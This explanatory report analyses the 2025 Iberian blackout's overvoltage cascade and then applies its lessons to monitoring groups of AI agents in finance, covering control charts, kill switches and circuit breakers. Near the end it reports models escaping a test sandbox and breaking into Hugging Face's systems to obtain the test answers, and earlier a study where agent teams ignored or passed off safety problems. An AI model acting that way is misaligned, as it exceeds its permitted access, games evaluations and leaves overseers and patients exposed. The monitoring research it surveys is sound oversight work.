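Most large wind and solar plants in Spain operated at a fixed power factor, as the rules required. Such a plant absorbs reactive power in proportion to its output, regardless of voltage. In *The Iberian Blackout*, Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate the effect at a power factor of 0.98, where a plant absorbs about 0.2 MVAr for each megawatt it produces. In the 48 seconds after 12:32:00, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. At that ratio they absorbed about 100 MVAr less, so the voltage rose.

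The plants behind the Granada transformer were producing 355 MW and absorbing 165 MVAr of reactive power. When the transformer tripped, the grid lost both. Without that absorption, the voltage rose at other plants, whose relays then disconnected them to protect their equipment.

An invented example shows how this spreads. Four neighbouring plants each hold the local voltage down by 3 kV, and something has just pushed it up to 418 kV:

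| Plant | Its relay trips at | Voltage before it trips | Voltage afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 418 kV | 418 kV | 421 kV |
| B | 420 kV | 421 kV | 424 kV |
| C | 423 kV | 424 kV | 427 kV |
| D | 426 kV | 427 kV | 430 kV |

If plant B's relay had been set to trip at 422 kV instead of 420 kV, the cascade would have stopped after the first plant. Each relay's setting is sensible for protecting its own plant, but together the relays bring down the grid, so this is another emergent interaction failure.

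Albustami and Taha reproduced the mechanism on a simulated grid with 26 large renewable plants, and then changed one condition at a time:

| Change to the simulation | Large plants lost before the area separated | Time from first trip to separation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 4.1 seconds |
| The grid keeps the absorption of plants that trip | 6 | 40 seconds |
| Plants adjust their reactive power to the voltage | 0 | No separation |

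The case in the middle row is physically impossible, but it isolates the cause. Without the loss of reactive power absorption, far fewer plants trip and the area stays intact ten times as long. The timings are only a rough guide, because the simulated grid lost generation faster than Spain's did. In the actual blackout, the lines to France opened 24 seconds after the Granada trip.

### A trip at a normal voltage

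The 400 kV side of the Granada transformer was at 417.9 kV when it tripped, which is within even the stricter European limit. The relay was measuring the other side, where the transformer's fixed setting made the voltage higher relative to its nominal level. The relay tripped the transformer without delay at 10% above that level. An operator watching the transmission voltage would have seen it rise by 16–17 kV in about a minute, but not cross a limit.

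The Badajoz plants also disconnected while the voltage was within Spain's permitted range. Spanish rules let the 400 kV network run at up to 435 kV on occasion, and they required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) gives the last reading from one of the Badajoz substations as 434.0 kV. An alarm at the legal limit would therefore have given almost no warning, even if every relay had followed the rules. The panel found that many did not, as some tripped below the required voltage and others lacked the delay meant to let brief spikes pass.

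The early signs also did not meet the criteria of Europe's official scale for classifying grid incidents. *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL* (2026) reproduces the panel's chapter on the scale. Voltage in Spain was more than 10% above nominal for 16 seconds, but the scale counts only violations longer than 30 seconds. The oscillations did not meet any of its criteria either. Officials use the scale to classify incidents afterwards, not as an alarm, but any live indicator with the same 30-second rule would have given no warning before the grid collapsed.

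### The reactors that stood idle

Spain had shunt reactors that could have lowered the voltage, but only about 58% of their capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators had disconnected some reactors minutes earlier because the voltage dipped during the oscillations. They had to reconnect them manually, which meant noticing the need, choosing a reactor and sending the command.

In the south of Spain, the connected reactors were absorbing about 1,300 MVAr, while reactors rated at 2,700 MVAr were out of service. This unused capacity was 16 times the absorption that the grid lost at Granada. According to Power Magazine, the panel's simulations indicate that larger reactive power margins could have prevented the cascade.

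Albustami, Almassalkhi and Taha (2026), in *The Race between Protection and Control*, assume that a manually switched reactor takes 30 seconds to act and an electronically controlled one 0.15 seconds. Those figures give the following usable warning before 12:33:18:

| Signal | Lead time | With a manual reactor | With an electronic reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage starts to climb, 12:32:00 | 78 seconds | 48 seconds | About 78 seconds |
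| Granada transformer trips, 12:32:57 | 21 seconds | −9 seconds | About 21 seconds |

Operators could have made little use of the 48 seconds in practice, because voltages had fluctuated noticeably since 10:30 that morning and nobody could have known at 12:32:00 that this rise was different. An operator who watched it for 50 seconds before acting would have been too late. The panel concluded that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds, and that only equipment that adjusts to the voltage automatically could have limited the rise.

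### Load shedding built for low frequency

After Spain and Portugal lost several large plants, the frequency of their grids fell and automatic load shedding disconnected customers. The panel found that the load shedding worked as designed in both countries. It could not stop the collapse because engineers had designed it for a grid whose only problem is too little generation.

By then the grid had too little generation, but only because high voltage was disconnecting the plants. Load shedding, which disconnects customers to make up for lost generation, reduces the current on the lines, so the lines absorb less reactive power and the voltage tends to rise. In Albustami and Taha's simulation, load shedding disconnected 6,600 MW of demand in half a second, the voltage at the plants rose to 31% above nominal, and the ten large plants still running tripped. Load shedding can also disconnect rooftop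 solar panels along with the houses beneath them, which reduces generation further.

Load shedding probably did not decide the outcome in Spain, since it started only after the collapse could no longer be stopped. Its failure still shows a limit of automatic protection. Because load shedding measures frequency and responds by disconnecting demand, its design assumes that the problem will be a shortfall, even though it needs no scenario for what causes one. In Spain the problem was different, and the equipment worked as designed, with no time for anyone to override it.

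The direct-current link to France is a smaller example. Operators had set it to constant power to help damp the oscillations, so it kept exporting Spanish electricity until 12:33:24, even though Spain was by then severely short of it.

Even much more inertia, another common proposal, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with the rest of Europe, according to the panel's simulations. Inertia is the momentum of heavy spinning generators, which slows changes in frequency. A more promising remedy is for plants to continuously adjust their reactive power in response to voltage. They then counteract a voltage rise whether it comes from the protocol for damping oscillations, a passing cloud or a tripped transformer, so their designers need to foresee fewer of the possible causes.

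### What operators could not see

Control room operators could not see some of the generation that was lost in the last minute. Besides the 500 MW reduction at large plants, about 208 MW of smaller wind and solar generation ramped down or disconnected. Demand on the local distribution grids also appeared to rise by about 317 MW, partly because rooftop solar units had switched off when the voltage was too high. Neither the national operator nor the local ones could monitor most solar units below 1 MW. The panel established the link afterwards with data from two manufacturers of the inverters that connect solar units to the grid.

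Operators also had no live figure for how much reactive power the generators were failing to provide, pv magazine reports. Spain's grid operator calculated how much each conventional generator should have absorbed or supplied only afterwards, for payments and monthly reports. A generator passed if 9 of the 12 readings in an hour were acceptable, and the rules did not specify how fast it had to respond. A plant could therefore meet the standard and still be no help in an emergency lasting one minute.

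There were too few phasor measurement units to reconstruct the oscillations fully, according to Digital Substation, a trade publication. The panel's static models reproduced only 3–4 kV of the 16–17 kV voltage rise at Granada. A stress test on such a model might have been as misleading as the planning model was in 1996.

### Warnings from earlier years

Slower warning signs had been available for years. An EPRI presentation (2025) cites a 2023 paper by an engineer at the Spanish operator, with charts of how many hours the voltage exceeded its limit and how many plants tripped as a result. Each trip resembled what happened at Granada on a smaller scale, but occurred on a day when the neighbouring plants had more margin.

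The operator had also recognised that renewable plants ought to help control the voltage. According to UKERC, it was waiting for regulatory approval to change the rules when the blackout happened. PV Tech's *Over-voltage triggered Iberian blackout* reports that the authorities changed them on 12 June 2025, about six weeks later. Even years of warning were not enough in this case, because the government procedure for changing the rules took longer.

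### What the operator and the generators dispute

The panel did not assign blame, and the companies involved disagree about who is at fault. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, said it had planned the day as usual, assuming that all generators would meet their legal obligations. The operator again denied any wrongdoing after the panel's final report, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*.

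The panel's figures support part of this defence. Several large conventional generators delivered the required reactive power less than 75% of the time that morning. Just before the voltage rise, conventional plants in the south were absorbing only 74 MVAr, compared with 2,300 MVAr for the renewable plants that could not respond to voltage. The panel did not conclude that the generators had broken the rules, because some may have had exemptions.

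The large power companies blame the grid operator, Red Eléctrica. In Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026), Marina Serrano, the president of their association, says that Red Eléctrica ran the grid that day with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation, which comes from conventional plants whose rotors turn in step with the grid. Serrano also says that it had not corrected a known weakness in voltage control despite repeated alerts. A synchronous plant in Andalusia had become unavailable the evening before. Red Eléctrica replaced it overnight but decided, after a security assessment in the morning, that it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day.

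Both accounts can be true, because running more plants or getting better performance from those already running would have increased the margin. The weakest part of the operator's position is that its security assessments were scenarios in which every generator complied, and it had no live data to show that some did not.

Spain's regulator, the CNMC, expects to close about fifty cases over the blackout in March 2027 and will leave Red Eléctrica's until last, according to Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026). By early December 2026 it had calculated its first fines, for minor infringements. El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reports that only three cases involve very serious charges, including those against Red Eléctrica's parent company and the power company Iberdrola.

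### Recommendations and progress by late 2026

The panel's recommendations, which are voluntary, address most of these weaknesses directly:

| Weakness | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Operators could not locate the source of oscillations | Install more phasor measurement units and use them to trigger prompt corrections |
| Nobody could see the reactive power reserve | Show operators the available margins in real time |
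| People had to switch the reactors | Control shunt reactors automatically |
| Defence plans responded mainly to low frequency | Detect and react to rapid voltage changes as well |
| Small solar units were invisible | Study their behaviour and give operators live data from local grids |
| The permitted voltage left no margin | Keep Spain's 400 kV network below 420 kV |

The panel also wants grid operators to develop indicators that show when the grid is weakened, before voltage changes rapidly, and to investigate every unexpected generator trip, even on a normal day. Investigating trips is cheap and needs no new sensors. Operators would treat each trip as a warning about settings that other plants may share.

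Spain has made the most visible progress on voltage control. Since 17 March 2026, renewable plants that pass a technical test can follow the operator's voltage-control instructions in real time instead of running at a fixed power factor. Acosta (2026), in *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables para dar un empujón*, reports that 15,000 MW had qualified by the end of October, out of a possible 32,500 MW. Not all qualified plants provide the service continuously, so the reserve available at any moment is below that total.

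In the meantime, the operator has kept more gas-fired plants running to hold the voltage steady. This extra generation is a buffer, like a bank's capital, and had cost wind and solar producers €120 million by September, according to Economía Digital's *El mecanismo antiapagón de Red Eléctrica le cuesta 120 millones* (2026). The regulator cut the operator's performance payment for 2025 by 84%, partly because of the extra gas, as Economía Digital's *La CNMC castiga a Red Eléctrica por disparar el uso de gas* (2026) reports.

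Preparations for the next blackout are further behind. In October the regulator warned that nobody had ever fully tested the process for restoring power, according to *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (González, 2026). The European Commission opened proceedings the same month because Spain had not published an updated emergency plan due in January, *Bruselas abre expediente a España por no actualizar su plan de respuesta* (RTVE, 2026) reports.

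### Screening for the next cascade

Albustami and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that control rooms still have no tool for determining how much fast voltage control they need. For each event on a list, their method calculates which relays would trip and how much reactive power would prevent the trips. They simulated 108 events on four model grids. Without any action, plants tripped 1,363 times. With the calculated actions, none tripped within two seconds, provided that the relays reset as soon as the voltage fell back below their limit. The grid could need much larger reserves if the relays reset only at a somewhat lower voltage, or if the measured voltage were slightly wrong.

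The earlier method of Albustami and Taha comes closer to an early-warning indicator. Like the simulated losses that control rooms already run every few minutes, it starts from the grid's present condition, but it checks whether any single event could start a chain of overvoltage trips. They tested it on their simulation of the blackout, at a point before the voltage began to rise. Of 74 possible events, it flagged all 33 that caused further trips in a full simulation, along with 11 harmless ones. A healthy grid should survive any single event, so finding 33 dangerous ones would have been a clear warning.

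The check took 220 seconds on one processor. If operators had started it at 12:22, when the second oscillation ended, they would have had the result more than six minutes before the voltage rise, ample time to connect reactors by hand. If they had started it when the voltage began to rise, it would have finished after the blackout.

The method still depends on a list of events, and it requires the relay settings and the voltages inside each plant, much of which Spain's grid operator did not have. The researchers also built the simulated grid to be fragile. No one knows how often the method would raise an alarm on the real Spanish grid on an ordinary sunny day, and operators would need to know this before they paid for extra gas plants in response to its alarms.

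## Monitoring populations of AI agents

Financial supervisors cannot see much of what AI agents do, because the agents do most of their work inside private firms. Spain's grid operator similarly could not see much of the equipment that switched off in the minute before the blackout. Most of the evidence on how to monitor groups of agents comes from simulations and set tasks, which cannot show how much warning a supervisor would get in a real market.

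### What to measure and who can measure it

| What to measure | Who can measure it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Messages and written reasoning | The firm that runs the agents | Outsiders have no access |
| Answers to a fixed set of questions | Anyone the firm allows to question the agents | Agents may act differently from how they answer |
| Orders and payments | Exchanges, banks and payment networks | The data may not show which orders come from AI |
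| Group outcomes, such as prices and withdrawals | Supervisors and often the public | They may change only once the failure has begun |

Similar behaviour is harder to measure because it requires comparing agents at different firms. A bank can see that its own agent is selling, but not that 20 other banks' agents are selling for the same reason. Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, proposes that authorities keep a dashboard for this. It would list which models firms use and for what, record major updates and incidents, and show whether firms depend on the same vendors or shift their money in similar ways.

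Current monitoring is much slower than real time. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority survey firms' use of AI every two years and supplement the survey with roundtables and meetings (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). Such a survey can show which firms use AI agents, but not what the agents are doing today.

Payment networks are better placed to act quickly. Bank Underground's *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025) points out that agents may come to depend on systems such as Visa, SWIFT and Stripe. Withdrawing access would then work as a kill switch, and even an imperfect one could discourage unwanted behaviour.

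### Control charts for groups of agents

Factories have long used control charts, which track one measurement and raise an alarm when it leaves its usual range. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, adapted the method to groups of language-model agents. They reduce the group's behaviour to one number in four steps:

1. Ask every agent the same questions at regular intervals.
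2. Convert each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. Compare the answers of every agent at every time, and place them on a scale where agents that answer alike are close together.
4. Compare the whole group at each time with the whole group at every other time, and give each time a single position on a line. If the group behaves much as it did before, its position hardly moves.

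The alarm limits come from earlier readings that the operator presumes to be normal:

limits = average ± k × standard deviation

If those readings average 10 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and k is 3, the alarm sounds below 8.5 or above 11.5. A larger k gives fewer false alarms but misses more real changes. If the readings follow a bell curve, k = 3 produces a false alarm about once in 370 readings, which is roughly four times a day at one reading a minute.

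Helm and colleagues tested the charts in a simulation with five agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The agents had to answer 50 questions, 40 with permanent answers and ten with answers that changed from time to time, as with a question about today's weather. Each agent started with only some of the answers and had to learn the rest by asking the others. Agents that never replaced an old answer fell to about 20% accuracy on the changing questions, no better than chance. Agents that updated their memories did much better, but the group's behaviour kept changing.

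That change set off repeated alarms on a chart whose limits the researchers had fixed using 200 rounds from early in the simulation. The agents were only learning, but the group's position had drifted below the lower limit. When the researchers recalculated the limits from the latest 200 rounds, the readings stayed mostly within them.

Adaptive limits can also adjust to harmful change. In the simulations, the adaptive chart clearly detected an abrupt change in one agent's behaviour but could miss a gradual change that did lasting damage to the other agents' accuracy. Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both ignore all legitimate learning and catch every harmful drift. They prove a narrower result about adaptive limits, which assumes that normal readings are independent and keep the same distribution. They acknowledge that their own simulated readings do not meet these assumptions.

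The dilemma may be less severe when the operator knows some of the right answers. The correct answers to 40 of the 50 questions never changed, so an operator could keep a fixed limit on accuracy for those and use adaptive limits for everything else. This would not help with questions of judgement, such as whether to sell a bond, where nobody knows the right answer in advance.

The method can't yet monitor agents in real time because the calculation in step 4 uses all the readings, including later ones. Monday's number, for example, depends partly on what happened on Friday. Helm and colleagues suggest ways to set the scale in advance, but these require a reference period in which the agents behave well. The chart also doesn't show which agent has changed. The researchers repeated the analysis with up to 100,000 agents, but they replaced the language model with a simpler stand-in to save money.

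### Two kinds of AI investor

The control chart treats agents as interchangeable, but an experiment published by the European Central Bank suggests that a supervisor also needs to know what kind of AI the agents use. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) simulated a mutual fund whose investors were independent AI agents, each deciding whether to redeem its shares or stay invested. The researchers varied the economic fundamentals, which determine how likely the fund is to default. When fundamentals are weak enough, the fund fails whatever the investors do, and when they are strong enough, it survives even if all the investors redeem. In between, its survival depends on how many redeem.

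Some of the investors used Q-learning, a method that learns by trial and error. It keeps a score for each possible action and adjusts the score after each result:

new score = old score + a × (payoff − old score)

Here a is the learning rate. Suppose that redeeming always pays 1, while staying pays 1.5 in four rounds out of five and nothing in the fifth. Staying is better, paying 1.2 on average. But if the investor's score for staying starts at 1.2, a is 0.5 and the fund defaults in the next round, the score falls to 0.6. The investor now prefers to redeem, and unless it sometimes tries staying, it never gets the good results that would correct the score. Economists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat burned by a hot stove will also avoid a cold one.

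The other investors were large language models, which reasoned from a written description of the situation and did not learn from earlier rounds. The results were very different:

| | Q-learning investors | Language-model investors |
|---|---|---|
| Strong fundamentals | All redeem, if there is some risk of default | None redeem |
| Intermediate fundamentals | All redeem | Some redeem, unpredictably |
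| Each investor also gets its own imprecise information about fundamentals | No effect | Their beliefs become more alike, and they act together |

The language models disagreed at intermediate levels because economic theory allows two outcomes there. Each investor does best by doing what all the others do, whether that is staying or leaving. Identical models with identical instructions formed different beliefs about what the others would do. The researchers found this by using another language model to classify the investors' written reasoning.

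The usual figures on a fund's health would give a supervisor some indication of whether language-model investors were likely to withdraw, but would be misleading for Q-learning investors, which withdrew even from a healthy fund. Data on the losses that Q-learning investors experienced in training would be more useful. For language models, it would also help to have their predictions of what other investors will do and the information they receive. Most of these data are available only from the firms that build or run the agents, so an ordinary feed of prices and withdrawals would not be enough.

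The experiment simulates one simple game. Real trading systems may combine language models with learning from past results, and could then have both weaknesses. Written reasoning is also an imperfect guide to how a model reached its decision. Danielsson warns that the explanations an AI gives after a decision are often wrong. The reasoning in this experiment came before the decision, but it may not have caused it.

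#### How many agents it takes

In a conference session transcribed in the Atlanta Fed's *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026), the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky described a simulation in which AI traders can watch the whole market. When they make up only about 6% of the market, prices begin to move in step and it goes through a series of crises. Kedrosky called the work experimental and gave few details of the model, so 6% should not be used as an alarm threshold.

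Kedrosky also gave an example from real prediction markets, where people bet on questions such as which words an official will use at a press conference. The Wall Street Journal reported that betting against every listed word had been profitable. About two hours later, according to Kedrosky, many newly written trading programs were doing the same, and the profit disappeared. This is an anecdote, and no market collapsed, but it shows how quickly separate programs can adopt the same strategy after a public signal.

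Thierry Foucault, a finance professor on the same panel, doubted that AI necessarily makes investors more alike. One marketplace offers more than 4,000 data sets, and two funds with the same algorithm may reach different conclusions if they buy different data. A supervisor would therefore do better to measure similarity by comparing what the agents do than by counting how many firms use the same model.

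### Agents that check each other

People cannot read every message in a large group of agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that having the agents monitor one another instead is less reliable than it sounds. The study compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers on the same software tasks. All the agents ran the same Claude model from Anthropic.

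In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so reaching 95% meant treating at least 27 of them. At $4,000 each, that already brings the average to $1,080. The program couldn't meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

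With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the team's program had a catch rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and only one and five points with the other two models. In another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. Testing a model on its own, or a team on one task, is therefore a poor guide to how a team will behave on a different task.

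Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program. When they found a problem outside their own part, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent. The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility. On average, a single agent's program caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than a team's. The difference shrank to four points after the researchers allowed for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. This supports their explanation, although the link was weaker for the news task. Another Claude model classified the agents' behaviour from their transcripts and had to support each finding with a quotation, but it also had access to the outcome of each run, which may have influenced its classifications.

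Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when they were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole system's safety, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before work began. An operator who wants agents to monitor each other should therefore name one that must act on a warning. Recording whether any agent has tested the whole system could also provide a warning before the system goes into use.

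These experiments used set tasks and partly invented data, and they covered only Claude models. Srinivasan and colleagues also treat the single agent's choice as correct. A hospital more concerned with cost might disagree, but few people would defend a team that missed patients because nobody ran the program.

### Danielsson's case for automatic responses

Even if an agent or an official notices trouble, the response may come too late. Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of teaching slides, argues that AI will shorten financial crises from days or weeks to minutes or hours. Danielsson reasons that banks try to maximise profit on most days, but care mainly about survival on perhaps one day in a thousand. When a shock arrives on such a day, a bank can either stay in the market or sell and withdraw its loans. If others are going to run, a bank loses less by running first.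 When the investment firm Archegos collapsed in 2021, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank acted early and lost little, while Credit Suisse and Nomura were slow and lost $5.5 billion and $2.87 billion.

Banks already use AI heavily to manage their cash. If the AI judges a shock to be mild, it may buy while others sell, which calms the market. If it judges that the bank's survival is at stake, it will sell as fast as possible. Danielsson adds that an AI has even more reason to run if it predicts that the authorities will respond slowly, so slow authorities make a crisis more likely and harder to stop.

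| Stage of a crisis | Danielsson's timescale |
|---|---|
| AI agents react to data and messages | Milliseconds to seconds |
| Firms withdraw cash and reduce risk | Minutes to hours |
| Margin calls spread, and clearing houses come under strain | Hours to days |
| Authorities respond with new policies and lending | Days to weeks |

Suppose an alarm sounds at the start, withdrawals become unstoppable after six hours, and officials need two days to set up emergency lending. The usable warning is 6 − 48, or −42 hours. A better indicator could not fix this, because the alarm is already as early as possible.

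Danielsson proposes that authorities build or buy their own AI systems and connect them directly to those of private firms. They could then query a firm's system about how it would respond to a particular shock, perhaps without needing the firm's confidential data. This would amount to a stress test that authorities could repeat every day. Danielsson also wants central banks to set up lending facilities that start automatically under rules announced in advance. If, under the announced rules, the central bank will step in once prices fall by 10%, a strategy that pays only after a 20% fall is no longer attractive to private systems.

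The timescales come from argument rather than measurement, and past crises support only part of that argument. The run on Silicon Valley Bank took hours without any AI agents, so fast runs are possible. But the Bank of England prepared its gilt purchases overnight in 2022, which suggests that officials can respond in much less than days or weeks when they have the power and the money.

Danielsson also partly acknowledges a tension in the proposals. AI learns from data, and there are few data on crises, so "when AI is needed the most, it knows the least." An authority that uses the same models as the banks would share their blind spots. The automatic lending facility is the strongest of the proposals because it follows a rule and needs no AI judgement. But someone has to write that rule in advance, so it is still a kind of scenario. Like load shedding in Spain, the facility could follow its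 rule correctly and still fail to help. A badly designed facility would also encourage banks to take more risk, or to push prices down to the level that triggers the lending.

### What the IMF and the Bank of England ask for

Neither the IMF nor the Bank of England treats monitoring as a replacement for stress tests. *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change* (Adrian, 2026), written for the IMF, recommends that supervisors watch AI-driven trading more closely, find out which strategies are likely to move together, and make sure that stress tests capture the speed of AI systems and their effects on each other. Better data would complement reserves of capital and cash, which Adrian still regards as central.

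In an April 2026 letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, Breeden rejected the committee's accusation that the Bank of England was waiting to see what happened with AI. The committee had also called for stress tests specific to AI. The Bank is monitoring how firms adopt AI, writing scenarios for its effects on markets and the economy, and working with foreign partners to simulate trading agents and learn when the agents start to behave as a herd. These simulations combine scenarios with monitoring, since researchers can discover interactions that nobody wrote into the scenario, and supervisors could use the results to decide what to look for in live data.

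The letter says that financial firms had not yet adopted the most advanced AI in a way that threatened the whole system, but that the risk could grow quickly. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) supports continued monitoring and asks for more work on agents in payments and financial markets. Breeden added in the June speech that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research.

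If that is still true, authorities have time to collect data on agents' normal behaviour before the agents control much money. They will need those data to set any alarm threshold. A survey every two years is too infrequent to provide them, because the technology changes within months.

### Halting a market of agents

Breeden also raised the possibility of market-wide limits on AI trading, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, for use if faulty models cause a collapse. Nenad Tomašev and colleagues have proposed circuit breakers for markets in which AI agents deal with each other. Their wider concern, according to Helm and colleagues, is that general intelligence may emerge from many interacting agents, none of which has it alone. If so, testing each agent separately would miss the most important risk.

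Past trading halts give some reason for hope, especially short ones that apply to everyone at once. But a halt helps human markets mainly by giving people time to find information, raise cash and decide to buy. The Q-learning investors in Anand and colleagues' experiment did not respond to new information, so a pause alone would probably delay their withdrawals without preventing them. The agents' owners would have to use the time to switch the agents off or change their instructions. Anand and colleagues suggest circuit breakers as one way to limit a run, but did not test them.

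Choosing a trigger is also difficult. A halt could start when prices fall by a set amount, as on stock exchanges, or when too many agents do the same thing. The second trigger would act earlier but cause more false alarms, because sensible agents also act alike after important news. Agents that learn from experience might also discover that it pays to sell just before a halt, which would recreate the magnet effect.

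Switching agents off can also cause damage. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record concerns among experts from industry and elsewhere that agents may act too quickly for kill switches and circuit breakers to stop them. Some also feared that shutting down a system might block payments across the financial system. Danielsson similarly argues that firms that depend on AI for essential work cannot simply turn it off. A safer design would stop an agent from starting new trades but let it complete payments it already owes.

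A halt also stops only agents that stay within the market. In a real incident in July 2026, according to Danielsson, two OpenAI models escaped from an isolated environment during a test of their hacking ability and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to get the test's answers. Pausing the original environment would not have stopped the models, because they had already left it.

### A claim that some collapses give no warning

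All of these measures need a signal to trigger them. In the preprint *Entropy Collapse* (2025, revised March 2026), Truong and Truong argue that many systems with strong feedback collapse abruptly and without the usual warning signs. Their main example is an AI model that trains repeatedly on its own output until it produces only a few kinds of answer. If the argument also applied to agents that copy each other, critical slowing down, one of those signs, would be useless for monitoring them.

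Their model has N options, each with a share P of the total. In every round, feedback makes popular options more popular, and a small amount of novelty is spread evenly over all of them:

new share = (1 − β) × P^α / (sum of all P^α) + β/N

Here α is the strength of the feedback and β is the amount of novelty. Take three options with shares of 40%, 30% and 30%, and let β be 0.1. If α is 1, the leader's share falls to 39% in the next round, and the options gradually become equal again. If α is 2, it rises to 46%, and the leader pulls away. The threshold between the two is

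α = 1/(1 − β)

or 1.11 in this example. With 50 options and β at 0.003, the threshold is 1.003. Once feedback passes it, diversity ends up at about 30% of its maximum, with no stable level in between. Reducing the feedback slightly does not restore the diversity.

The proof assumes that feedback follows this kind of power rule, that its strength and the amount of novelty stay constant, and that novelty favours no option. Truong and Truong find that diversity declines gradually when feedback is linear, and they accept that the usual warning signs can work in that case.

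They assert that there is no warning in a remark without a proof, and their own calculation of the threshold points the other way. It shows that a small departure from equal shares is multiplied by (1 − β) × α in each round. If random disturbances keep pushing the shares apart, this factor is the lag-1 autocorrelation, and it approaches 1 at the threshold:

| Feedback α (threshold 1.003) | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Recovery time |
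|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.4 rounds |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 9 rounds |
| 0.99 | 0.987 | 77 rounds |
| 1.00 | 0.997 | 333 rounds |

This is critical slowing down, in the very model that is supposed not to have it. An operator might still get no usable warning. Measuring a recovery time of 333 rounds takes about 50 recoveries, or more than 16,000 rounds, and feedback may not stay constant for that long. Truong and Truong also observed that the collapsed state can exist slightly below the threshold, so a large enough shock could cause a collapse before recovery had slowed much further. (This contradicts another remark in the preprint, which says that equal shares are the only stable outcome below the threshold.)

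"Abrupt" here describes how far the final state jumps when feedback crosses the threshold, not how quickly the system gets there. By the preprint's formula, halving the distance above the threshold roughly doubles the time the collapse takes. If each round means retraining a model, people might have weeks to notice that its answers were becoming less varied, but they might have only seconds if each round is an exchange of messages between agents.

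Truong and Truong recommend keeping feedback below the threshold, which requires measuring it while the system runs. They tested the theory on a very small language model with a 50-token vocabulary, where the collapse began at feedback about 15% stronger than the formula predicts. They did not test groups of interacting agents, so an operator would first have to find out how strongly its agents copy each other and whether the power rule describes them.
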